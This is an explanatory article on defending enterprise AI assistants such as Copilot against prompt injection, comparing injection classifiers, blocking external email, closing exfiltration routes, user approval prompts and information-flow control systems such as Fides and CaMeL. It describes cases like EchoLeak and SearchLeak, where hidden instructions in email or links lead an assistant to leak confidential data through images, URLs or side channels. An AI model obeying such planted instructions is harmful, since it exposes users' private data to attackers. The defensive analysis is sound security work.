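A classifier reads incoming text and estimates how likely it is to contain an injected instruction. If the likelihood is high enough, the software removes the text before the model receives it. This filter is useful against careless or copied attacks and requires no change to the assistant's functions.

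The classifier's main drawback is false alarms, because ordinary business email is full of instructions. "Please send me the updated figures by Friday" could be a normal request from an auditor or an attempt at theft. The difference depends on who the sender is and what they are entitled to, which the classifier can't determine from the sentence. A strict setting would hide the auditor's email from the assistant, but a lenient one would let more attacks through.

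The classifier in EchoLeak and the protections in ReLeak failed against text that researchers wrote with those defenses in mind. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that classifiers and similar defenses with near-perfect published results usually fail against attacks tailored to them.

### Excluding outside email

A company can keep outside text away from the model. After EchoLeak, SOC Prime's *CVE-2025-32711 Vulnerability* reported that Microsoft offered data loss prevention tags that stop Copilot from processing external email. With these tags, the hidden instruction in the payroll officer's inbox would never reach the model, however well the attacker wrote it.

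SOC Prime warns that such controls limit what Copilot can do. The payroll officer corresponds mostly with colleagues and might hardly notice. But the sales analyst's customers are all outside the company, so her assistant could no longer summarize a negotiation or find a delivery date a customer had requested.

Outside text may also arrive in a supplier's shared file or calendar invitation, or in a customer's message that an employee pastes into an internal report. The report has an internal author and the company's usual permissions, so a rule based on the sender's address would let it through. To catch the pasted message, the software would have to record its origin when someone copied it.

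A less drastic choice is to give the assistant two separate modes, one in which it can read outside email but not the pay document, and one in which the reverse is true. Either mode removes a condition for theft, but the officer couldn't ask a question that needs both sources, such as whether the quoted course fee fits the training budget.

### Closing the routes out

If data can't leave, an injected instruction can do much less harm. The application's code can refuse to load external images, remove links from answers, and run generated programs without a network connection.

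Finding every route by which data can leave is difficult. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and one of the ReLeak flaws all passed data through Microsoft services that the browser was allowed to contact. Varonis therefore advises companies to review their list of approved domains and to treat any service that fetches user-supplied URLs as a possible route for data to leave. If such a service will contact any server on request, even a short list that includes it doesn't prevent leaks.

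Varonis recommends cleaning an answer before the browser displays any of it, because SearchLeak succeeded in the moment between display and cleaning. Files that the assistant creates have to be checked before any other program, including one running in the background, opens them.

Searching outgoing requests for confidential text is a weaker control than blocking the requests, because an attacker can disguise the text or leak a secret without sending any confidential text. For example, an attacker could make the application send a request only if the sales team will get raises next year. Whether the request arrives would reveal the answer, and inspecting its content may not prevent the leak.

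Each new feature adds to the work of keeping data in. Faisal notes that Copilot's abilities to display images, write files and run code each became a route for data to leave. A company could switch them off for staff who handle the most sensitive documents, but those staff would lose charts, automatic reports and calculations. An assistant that only answers questions about internal documents needs few outside connections, but one that books travel or writes to customers couldn't do its job if all outbound requests were blocked.

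### Asking the user to approve

If the assistant needs to send data outside the system, the software can ask the user before it sends anything. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a test for when to do this. Unless a person supervises it, for example by approving its actions, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted text, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally.

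The quality of the approval depends on what the person sees. The payroll officer learns nothing from "Allow Copilot to continue?", but the theft would be obvious if the request named the recipient, showed the exact text and listed the pay document as a source. The software should write this request from its own records, because a model influenced by the hidden instruction might describe the action as a routine reply.

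A click counts as approval only if the user knows what it authorizes. The victims of SearchLeak and CoSnitch clicked a link that gave no sign it would search their email.

Confirmation also takes time, and people stop reading notices that are nearly always harmless. If an officer approves 40 messages a day and one in 10,000 is an attack, the officer will see about one attack a year among roughly 10,000 ordinary requests. Asking only when private data is about to go to someone outside would make the notices rarer and more useful. To do this, the software has to track which data is private and where each part of the message came from.

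### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control keeps this record. It attaches a label to every piece of data, carries the label through each step and checks it before an action. The label has two parts. The confidentiality part lists who may read the data, and the integrity part records whether it came from a trusted source. When a program combines x and y into a new result,

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

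and the result counts as trusted only if both x and y do. Liu applies the same reader rule to summaries in an agent's memory. Before the assistant sends a message, ordinary code checks that every recipient is a permitted reader and that the decision to send came from trusted text.

The training company's email counts as untrusted, and its readers are the officer and the training company. The pay document is trusted, and its readers are the finance director and the payroll group, which includes the officer. The officer asks the assistant to reply to the email and confirm the course date. The table compares the reply the officer wants with one that the hidden instruction might produce.

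| | Reply with the course date | Reply that adds the planned raises |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the text | The email | The email and the pay document |
| Who may read the text | The officer and the training company | Only the officer |
| Recipient | The training company | The training company |
| Who asked to send this text | The officer | The hidden instruction |
| Decision | Permitted | Refused |

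The second reply fails both checks, and failing either one would stop it. The check on readers protects the pay document even if the software is wrong about who asked for the message. The check on trust also prevents harm that involves no secrets, such as the assistant deleting the officer's calendar because of instructions in an email.

The simplest way to apply labels makes an assistant almost useless. A model draws on its whole context for every word, so the software would have to give everything the model writes the combined label of everything in the context. If the context held both the email and the pay document, even a reply containing only the course date would be labelled as untrusted and readable only by the officer, so the software would refuse to send it.

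Fides, a system that Microsoft researchers describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025), reduces this problem by hiding data from the model that plans the work. The software stores the email outside the planning model's context and gives the model only a name for it, such as "email 1", which the model can pass to a tool without reading the email. If the planning model needs a detail, a separate model reads the email and returns an answer in a restricted form, such as a date, which can be wrong but can't contain an instruction.

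Fides was tested on AgentDojo, a public set of tasks in which agents handle email, banking and travel while an attacker plants instructions in the data. It could complete a wider range of tasks securely than simpler forms of label tracking. Its guarantees don't depend on the model recognizing an attack, because ordinary code enforces the stated policy.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) goes further with a system called CaMeL. One model reads only the officer's request and writes a short program to find the email, extract the date and send a reply. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and extracts the date. Software runs the program, records the source and permitted readers of every value, and checks the policy before each tool call. Because the program is written before any model reads the email, the hidden instruction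 can't add a step to it.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84 percent for an assistant without the defense. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task slower and more expensive. The hardest tasks are those where the next step depends on a document's contents. If the officer asks the assistant to "do whatever this email asks", a program written in advance can't list the steps.

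Some later designs use simpler software but limit the agent more tightly. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action. In the strictest, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. This would suit an assistant that directs questions to the right department, but not one that has to read and summarize email.

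Even with labels, the hidden instruction could still lead the second model to extract the wrong date, and the officer might then miss the course. CaMeL's designers also acknowledge that information can leak through side channels, for example when the number or timing of a program's actions depends on a secret. Someone also has to write the policies and assign the first labels. If the pay document were marked as readable by anyone when it entered the system, the software would let it go to the training company.

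CaMeL also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025) criticize this assumption in *Operationalizing CaMeL* and propose screening the request first, which would bring back some of the weaknesses of a classifier. The assumption can fail, as in SearchLeak and CoSnitch, where a stranger's text arrived as the user's own. The check on trust would have accepted that text. The check on readers could still have blocked sending the victim's email to an unknown server, because it tests whether the recipient may read the data, regardless of who gave the order.
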